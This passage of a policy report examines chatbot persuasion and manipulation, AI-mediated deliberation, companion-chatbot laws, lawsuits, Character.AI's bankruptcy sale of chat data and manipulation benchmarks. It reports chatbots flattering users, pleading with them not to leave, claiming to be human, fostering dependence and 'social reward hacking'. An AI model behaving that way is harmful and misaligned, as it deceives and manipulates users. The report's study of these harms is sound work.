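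Rival attempts to manipulate voters cancel out only if the rivals have similar reach and skill, and a market with a few dominant assistants may not provide such rivals. Cancelling out also protects the election result more than the voters. If two chatbots mislead someone in opposite directions, that person may vote as they would have anyway but understand the issue no better.

People have been wrong about new media before. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and the US Senate held hearings on them. Decades later Carol Tilley, a historian of comics, examined Wertham's papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence. But the research on German radio and Fox News shows that some worries were justified, so past panics are a reason to measure the effects of new media rather than assume there are none.

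Respect for adults' choices is a separate objection, and it would hold even if the effects were large. People have always taken voting advice from unions, churches and better-informed friends, and it would be odd to stop them from asking a chatbot. The Los Angeles voter knew what outcome she wanted and asked for help achieving it. Many people are also wary of using chatbots this way without anyone protecting them. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of American adults said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for.

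This objection is strong against stopping people from asking for advice, but much weaker against a rule that advisers must not secretly work for someone else, since people usually assume that the adviser they choose doesn't.

Voters also need better information than they are getting. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 53% of Americans thought the Republican Party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and 47% thought the same of the Democratic Party's. A chatbot that is right about voting rules 92% of the time may be better than a rumour or a campaign leaflet, though not better than the official website.

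### Machines that look for common ground

AI can also help people govern themselves. James Fishkin, a political scientist who designs public consultations, argues that democracies struggle to combine equality, mass participation and careful discussion. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require any discussion. A citizens' assembly allows careful discussion, but usually among no more than 200 people.

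In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator that might ease this conflict. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who saw reasoned discussion as the basis of legitimate decisions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

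Each member of a small group first writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A reward model then predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, based on what that person wrote. The software turns these predictions into a ranking for each person and combines the rankings like votes in an election. Members vote on the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The software uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

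If the machine added up scores for how strongly people felt, someone could gain influence by exaggerating. Counting rankings avoids this because a ranking shows only which statement a person prefers.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, by more than 56% to less than 44%, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

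Chai chose its chatbot's replies in much the same way, but its reward model predicted whether a user would send another message. The same technique can therefore be used for different purposes.

Endorsement is also a proxy, and a statement that everyone accepts can still be wrong or evasive. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, because people should be free to reason together without a system pulling them towards agreement. Whoever chooses the voting rule or the training data also shapes the outcome, so an AI mediator used by a whole country would raise the same worry about power as a chatbot.

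Many people may not want to take part in discussions run with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that people were less willing to join these than discussions run by humans, and expected them to be worse, especially if they were sceptical about AI in general. Most had probably never tried one, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments judged statements they had read. If sceptics stay away, the discussion will represent the public less well, even if the mediator is fair.

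AI mediation also shortens the mediator's work more than the participants'. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Faster software doesn't remove the shortage of attention that Simon described.

Simpler tools have already supported discussion on a larger scale. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford University platform that hosted video discussions among more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025, ideally in groups of eight to 15. The software manages the queue of speakers and the agenda, but doesn't write the group's conclusions. It also privately encourages quiet members to contribute, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has barely discussed. In a randomised trial in Finland, opinions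 shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person or by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on this platform without one.

Enríquez and colleagues favour tools of this kind, which help citizens discuss an issue without deciding it for them. They want developers to judge such systems by the quality of the discussion rather than by engagement, and warn that users may prefer being validated to being challenged. Online meetings are cheaper, but Gelauff and colleagues say they haven't managed to reproduce the coffee breaks and shared meals at which people who disagree get to know each other.

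## Laws, lawsuits and regulators

Most new chatbot laws aim to protect children and people in crisis. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve American states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. On 28 October New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second, much stricter law. The European Union and China have rules that also cover manipulation of adults.

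| Rule | In force from | Whom it protects | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Disclosure, suicide and self-harm |
| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | Under-18s | Twelve "unsafe" features, such as simulated emotion and flattery |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Everyone | Manipulation that causes significant harm |
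| China's rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties towards minors | Dependence, obstacles to leaving, use of chat data |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that responds in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, because people use it for much more than work. Whether the law covers general-purpose assistants matters because far more people turn to them for company than to dedicated apps.

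### Telling users it is software

All twelve state laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the details differ. For adults, SB 243 requires this only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, so an app that openly sells AI characters may not have to tell adults. New York's first law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice to every user at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Washington's law requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

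Michal Luria pointed out that nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI. A notice is unlikely to weaken an attachment that formed despite this knowledge. It is more useful against outright lies, such as the Nastia character's claim to be human, and Washington's rule addresses those lies most directly.

SB 243 also requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Few children will see this reminder, since those in the Common Sense Media survey who had used AI the day before had spent only about an hour on it.

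### Suicide and self-harm

Under SB 243, a company may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. All twelve states require something similar, and the duty covers adults as well as children. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, companies must use clinical expertise to decide how to respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number.

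Hawaii's law and SB 243 both require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues count this requirement as an indirect reference to clinical practice, but they omit SB 243 when they write that only Oregon's and Hawaii's laws contain any reference, even an indirect one.

From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The office will publish the data, which should give outsiders regular access to a figure that companies now release only by choice. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting distress. It also won't show whether anyone called the helpline.

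Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Users can therefore enforce the law themselves, though they would have to show that the violation caused their injury.

### New York's twelve features

Most of the twelve state laws also require companies to take reasonable steps against emotional manipulation of minors or against rewards that keep them talking. SB 243's extra protections for minors cover only disclosure, breaks and sexual content.

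The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text of New York's second law, goes much further. A chatbot may not suggest to anyone under 18 that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even when playing a fictional character. It may not imply that it has a personal relationship with the child, flatter them, make emotional appeals or ask about their feelings unprompted. It also may not encourage them to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help. The law also restricts sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, disordered eating or drug use. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

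A companion that told a 15-year-old "Please don't leave, I need you" would break at least two of these rules, by claiming an emotion and by making an emotional appeal. But "before you go, I want to say one more thing" might not break any. The only rule about engagement covers replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails, and a harmless cliffhanger doesn't obviously do that. The law could therefore allow the tactic that kept people longest in the farewell experiments.

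Some of the prohibitions in New York's law are also vague. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law doesn't define flattery, so a company can't be sure how warmly a chatbot may praise a good essay. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define a violation either. If each flattering reply counted as a violation, forty replies could lead to penalties of up to $1 million.

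The Business Council of New York State, a lobbying group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version of the bill, that the bill would cover tutoring software, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final law exempts tools for research, technical assistance and similar purposes, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a homework assistant that can also chat about football is still covered.

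The restriction on memory could cause the most practical problems. A chatbot may not use anything about a child's health, well-being or personal life that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This would make it harder for the chatbot to build an intimate bond with a child, but it could also stop a tutor from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. It could make a chatbot less safe too, because a child who mentions suicide on three nights may need more help than one who mentions it once. The law contains no exception for using such information to protect the child.

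ABC News reports that in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. An audit can adapt to new tactics more easily than a fixed list can, but how much it protects children depends on what the auditors measure. Newsom also signed a law against addictive social media features for under-16s.

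### The EU's harm test

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation of people of any age. To show that a chatbot broke the ban, a regulator must establish that:

1. the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
2. these had the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
3. the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made
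4. that decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

Distorting people's behaviour is enough to meet the second condition, even if the company didn't want to. The word "purposefully" in the first condition may give companies more room to argue. But the European Commission recognised in its February 2025 guidelines that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. Researchers think many of the pleas and much of the flattery arise this way.

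The fourth condition rules out much of what the experiments have measured, because keeping someone on an app for another 82 seconds is not a significant harm. Doing so every evening for a year might be, if it led to severe dependence, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was reasonably likely to cause this. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues would not help much, because it found no measurable effect of warmth on emotional health.

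A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm. Loneliness isn't listed, so a company that exploited a lonely but healthy and prosperous adult might escape the ban.

Advertisements, charity appeals and flattering shop assistants all influence people, so without the harm test the ban could make much of ordinary commerce illegal. But the test also makes the Act better suited to punishing companies whose chatbots talk people out of their savings than to stopping chatbots from gradually taking up people's evenings.

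### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules deal with dependence more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. Providers had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a staff member had to take over the conversation. The draft also required separate consent before companies could train models on users' conversations.

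The regulator and four other agencies issued the final rules in April 2026. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, also bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

Unlike the EU's ban, a rule against obstructing exits doesn't require proof of harm, so it could apply to a single manipulative reply to a user's goodbye. But regulators have to decide when a sad reply counts as obstruction, since the user can close the app anyway. The same rules require chatbots to avoid content that the government considers a threat to national security or social order, so they may protect users from a company's influence while increasing the state's.

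### Checking users' ages

Laws that protect only minors depend on companies knowing which users are minors. SB 243's extra duties apply only to users the company knows are under 18, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Colorado requires companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this in some cases. Connecticut instead bans companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions.

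Under New York's second law, a company no longer benefits from not knowing a user's age, because it may provide the twelve features only after checking that the user is not a minor. It can take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are over 18. Every adult in New York who wants a companion with simulated feelings will therefore have to go through an age check.

Companies must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that either doesn't require a government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards. These precautions are sensible, because age checks have already leaked data. In October 2025, Discord, a messaging platform, said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users. People who confide in a romantic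 companion have particular reason not to want their conversations linked to their passport.

Ambrose (2026) opposes checking every user's age in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology-policy think tank. Ambrose proposes that parents instead mark a phone or computer as a child's when they set it up, and that the device pass that signal to apps and websites. This would avoid collecting identity documents from adults, but it would work only if parents used it, since a teenager with an old, unmarked phone would get the adult version.

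Ambrose also warns that bans and restrictions could cut children off from useful tools. The trials described earlier can't settle this, because none tested children. Among adults, the lack of a lasting benefit from warmth suggests that most users would lose little if chatbots became less warm. That result may not apply to a teenager with nobody else to talk to, though New York's law would still let that teenager use a chatbot for information or advice.

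### Washington

The US Congress has not passed laws to match the states'. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, relies more on parents. Ambrose reports that it would let them set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Neither bill had become law when New York acted in October.

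President Trump has also warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's plan for a national law would spare state rules on child safety, so the companion laws probably have a better chance of surviving than other state AI laws, at least where they protect minors.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they earn money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but it could reveal what the companies train their chatbots to maximise. It may take years, as the agency began a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until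 September 2024.

### Lawsuits over deaths and deception

Courts have so far decided little about whether companion chatbots cause deaths. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide that year. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had drawn him into a sexual and romantic relationship and contributed to his death. The companies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, LegalReader reported. Character.AI also settled with other families that year, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. These cases ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

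OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's second law in the state Assembly, cited Raine's death as a reason to pass it. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

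State attorneys general warned the companies before suing them. In August 2025, 44 of them signed a letter from the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) that ended, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." In December, 42 of them asked for stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies, which can harm adults as well. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

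Kentucky alleges that Character.AI preyed on children and led them to harm themselves. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order against what the complaint calls "dangerous technology". The company had barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, but the Kentucky Attorney General objects in the complaint that the ban was incomplete because minors could still use other features, such as interactive stories.

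Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups. The allegations have not been tested in court. The states rely on consumer protection law, which also covers adults and does not require a special statute on chatbots.

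Regulators have also used data protection law. Italy's privacy authority temporarily blocked Replika in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and in 2025 it fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for processing people's data and did not check users' ages, although the company claimed to exclude minors. The authority didn't have to prove that the chatbot had manipulated or hurt anyone, so the case was easier than one under the AI Act would be. However, a company could correct these faults without changing any of the tactics it uses to prolong conversations.

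### Who gets Character.AI's chats

Neither SB 243 nor New York's second law restricts the sale of old conversations when a company fails. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. If the court approves those terms, people with claims over past harm may have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner. Lawsuits may therefore do less to deter a company already close to failure.

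In Character.AI's bankruptcy, Disney made an opening offer of $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, excluding the app and users' chats. The rest was for sale separately. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that dozens of state attorneys general told the court on 14 October that any sale had to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. In all, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a buyer. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the standard contract the company filed in November contained none of them.

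On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created the day before, as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed deal didn't require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and didn't limit how it could use or resell the data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Dupré reports that the judge made the company name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

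Later that month, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says the company held chats from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors. Each chat was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

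The states asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. They pointed to the company's privacy policy, which told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). However, Bot Mutiny argues that a safeguard in bankruptcy law applies only if a company promised not to transfer users' data, and that this policy made no such promise. Both readings are possible, since a company can refuse to sell data separately but still let it pass to whoever buys the business.

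The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the next day that Smirks and Pangs had won. Reported prices differ mainly in whether they include non-cash consideration. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the price at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney's $20 million licence is a separate sale.

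The company says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. This meets part of the states' demand, but the states also objected to the sale of chats that users had written as minors. Someone who talked to a character at 15 and is now 19 has an adult account, and a child who gave a false age may have one too. For adults, the company says the buyer will run the app rather than trade in data and is committed to its privacy standards. That commitment would protect users better if it were a condition of the sale.

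The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. The company expects to complete them around 31 December, the day before New York's second law takes effect.

### Free speech and political opinion

American courts have yet to decide whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Garcia's case, allowed most of it to proceed and wrote that she was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court ruled on the question.

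If chatbot output counts as speech, courts could strike down New York's list of features because it bans particular kinds of content. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but states already had the power to keep pornography from children, and they have no established power to protect children from flattery. New York could reply that it is regulating how a product behaves rather than what anyone wants to say. Disclosure rules are probably safer, since courts have often let governments require companies to state plain facts.

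Political persuasion gets even less attention from lawmakers. Tobey and colleagues find four themes in the state laws, and none of them concerns it. New York's second law bars a chatbot from presenting a view to a minor as its personal opinion, which would cover telling a 17-year-old whom it would vote for. The chatbot could still list twenty facts in favour of one candidate, and in several of the experiments, long lists of factual claims made chatbots persuasive.

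Europe has more rules on politics, but they leave gaps. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, it would be hard to show that a changed vote significantly harmed the voter or anyone else. The Act separately treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, but an assistant that people use for recipes and homework isn't intended for that, and the EU has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. EU rules on political advertising require labels on paid messages but don't cover an owner who slants a chatbot's ordinary answers. The largest social media platforms must also assess risks to elections and offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. A chronological feed is one way to meet the second duty, but it did not measurably change people's political attitudes in the 2020 experiments.

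An American law against false political claims by chatbots would be hard to defend, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that the Constitution can protect false statements. A law that made companies disclose when someone had paid or instructed a chatbot to favour a candidate would have a better chance, because it would tell voters something they don't already know, unlike a notice that they are talking to software.

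## Testing systems for manipulation and changing what they optimise

A rule against manipulation is hard to enforce unless someone can measure manipulation. Gausen lists five ways to measure it, roughly in order of cost: checking whether a model refuses to manipulate people, having it talk to simulated users, asking experts to attack it, studying logs of real use, and running randomised trials. Researchers rely mostly on refusal tests and simulated users because they can repeat these for every new model. These tests show what a model writes but not how it affects people.

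### Scripted prompts and simulated users

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models grade every reply, including their own. Each prompt was meant to provoke one of six behaviours, such as sycophancy, posing as a person or favouring the developer's products. On average, 48% of replies showed the intended behaviour, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sycophancy appeared in only 13% of the replies tested for it. "User retention" appeared in 77%, but DarkBench uses the term to mean fostering a sense of friendship, not bringing people back.

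The 48% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour. It also includes cases where a model wrote misinformation on request, which isn't manipulation of the user. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested companionship more closely in *INTIMA*. They used 53 Reddit posts about AI companions to draw up a list of behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and then had language models write 368 messages that showed them. They used a grader model to check each reply for signs that it encouraged a bond or set a boundary. All four models tested, from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, encouraged bonds more than they set boundaries. Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but among the least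 likely to set boundaries when users disclosed loneliness or grief.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model behaves as a user grows more attached, which a single message can't show. A second language model played four users, including a recently widowed retiree, and in each role pressed for a closer bond over up to 12 messages. Graders scored each of the tested model's replies from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond).

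| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| An older fast version of Grok | 0.99 |

One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7". Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more than size. The models tested were free to use in April 2026, and the companies have since released newer ones.

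The scores in the table come from a Claude model, which also played the users. A second grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order, so favouritism probably doesn't explain Claude's low scores. But the graders disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether pressure from the user made a model worse. The Claude grader gave 52% of replies a zero, while GPT-5.2 gave 9%. If a model sets a boundary at first and drifts to a neutral reply under pressure, the Claude grader might record a rise from 0 to 1 while GPT-5.2 scores both replies as 1. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between models. The worst model scored 7.1 times as high as the best with one grader and 2.4 times as high with the other.

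Adding graders helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA with three graders, and each gave a different answer in only about 1.6% of cases, but they could still have been wrong together. Simulated users are another weakness. *CogManip* (2026), which covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios, acknowledges that such users may lack the changeable emotions and stubbornness of real people.

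### Whether people change their choices

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements with the model, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt or false urgency, in one version and not to deceive anyone in another. A control group read cards that favoured the same side. Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on the investments they had picked.

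When told to manipulate, the model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. Yet the two versions usually changed minds about equally often. Both versions made people more likely than the cards did to sign a petition and to stake their bonus, but neither clearly affected whether people would pay to try a supplement.

Counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to tell whether they work. Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that failed to change people's minds, perhaps because the model used them when someone resisted. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a company can't safely assume that results from one country hold in others.

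The control group read cards instead of talking to an honest chatbot, so part of the effect may come from conversation itself. The funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone made a choice that was bad for them. They also left out companionship and romance. Neither this study nor the trial in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which measured the beliefs of 1,035 people straight after a conversation, can show how long the changes lasted.

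### OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores

OpenAI regularly publishes a score for emotional reliance, the share of replies that follow its rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 default model to 0.976 for the October version. The company built the test around cases its models had handled badly, so the August score doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies broke the rules.

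A newer version uses simulated users and counts every reply in a long conversation. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the score fell from 0.989 for the June model to 0.961 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for paying users in August. OpenAI considers the two comparable and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users, but the share of test replies that broke the rules rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. If each reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation of 20 would rise from 20% to 55%. Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both figures too high, and the test cases are deliberately difficult. Even so, a small difference between scores close to 1 can matter to someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

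OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance for under-18s. It also states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. These scores don't measure whether users became dependent, and they are hard to compare. In a review of GPT-5.6, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that changes in method often make new scores incompatible with old ones, and he wanted companies to test each other's models.

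### Socioaffective alignment

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the month-long trial of warm and cool chatbots, has also proposed a broader aim for companies. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers trying to make AI do what people want usually treat a person's wishes as fixed, and the person's ratings as a measure of how well the system meets them. But after months with a companion, a user may come to want more of its company and may rate its replies generously out of affection.

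Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues, such as flattery, to raise its score in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Socioaffective alignment means judging a system by how it affects the user over the whole relationship, including how it changes what they want.

This raises three conflicts within the user, each tied to a basic psychological need. The first concerns competence, since a student may want an essay written tonight but also want to be able to write one next year. The second concerns autonomy, because if a system shapes a person's preferences, those preferences don't prove on their own that it serves that person. The third concerns relationships, because a companion can relieve loneliness while making ordinary friendships, with their arguments and compromises, seem like too much trouble.

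The proposal has no formula for settling these conflicts. Asking users what they want on reflection doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone who has drifted away from friends during a year with a companion may sincerely say they are happier. Kirk and colleagues want more research on real users, and tools that show people patterns in the relationship that they might not endorse if they noticed them.

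### Rewarding what people endorse later

One way to put part of this into practice is to add people's later opinion to the score that selects replies:

score = (1 − *w*) × predicted approval now + *w* × predicted endorsement a week later

Here *w* is the weight on the later opinion. In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot at one in the morning that he wants to resign.

| Reply | Approval now | Endorsement later | Score, *w* = 0 | Score, *w* = 0.2 | Score, *w* = 0.5 |
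|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a furious letter | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Writes a calm letter and suggests sending it tomorrow | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Refuses and recommends therapy | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The furious letter scores highest until *w*, the weight on later endorsement, passes about 0.29, and above that the calm letter does. A small weight of 0.2 therefore doesn't change which response scores highest. The refusal never scores highest, so rewarding later endorsement needn't produce a chatbot that lectures people.

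Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2025 with chatbots that advised shoppers. They trained some on ratings that simulated shoppers gave immediately, and others on ratings given after the shoppers saw how a purchase turned out. When real people tried the chatbots, they were more satisfied with those trained on the later ratings and more often got what they wanted from them. But a shopper soon finds out whether a product has the promised features. In Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations favourably, and they might have done the same a week later. Many users would also ignore a follow-up question, and the ones most harmed might be the least likely to answer.

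### Changing feeds and chatbots

Feeds can also rank posts by users' stated preferences, although in the Twitter audit this did little to reduce attacks on the other political side. Another option is to reward approval across political divides. Suppose 90% of one party and 10% of the other approve of one post, while 45% of both approve of another. Ranking by average approval favours the first post, 50% to 45%, but ranking by approval in the party that likes each post less favours the second, 45% to 10%. X already uses a more elaborate version of this method to decide which user-written corrections to display beneath posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had related aims but ranked whole feeds, found only a very small drop in polarisation.

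For chatbots, the change with the best evidence is making them less relationship-seeking by default. In the month-long trial, this reduced attachment without measurably reducing emotional health or helpfulness. But some people felt more negative towards the least relationship-seeking version after saying goodbye to it, so a moderately low level may be a better target than the lowest.

A neutral farewell is simpler still. In the Jessie experiment, people left much sooner after a neutral farewell than after the hook, and Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without pressing users to stay. No trial has shown that neutral farewells improve users' lives over several months.

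The case for break reminders is weaker. OpenAI encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions but has not published evidence that teenagers take them. Internal TikTok documents that became public in 2024 showed that a prompt after an hour's use reduced teenagers' average time on the app from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better, as Allcott and colleagues found with social media.

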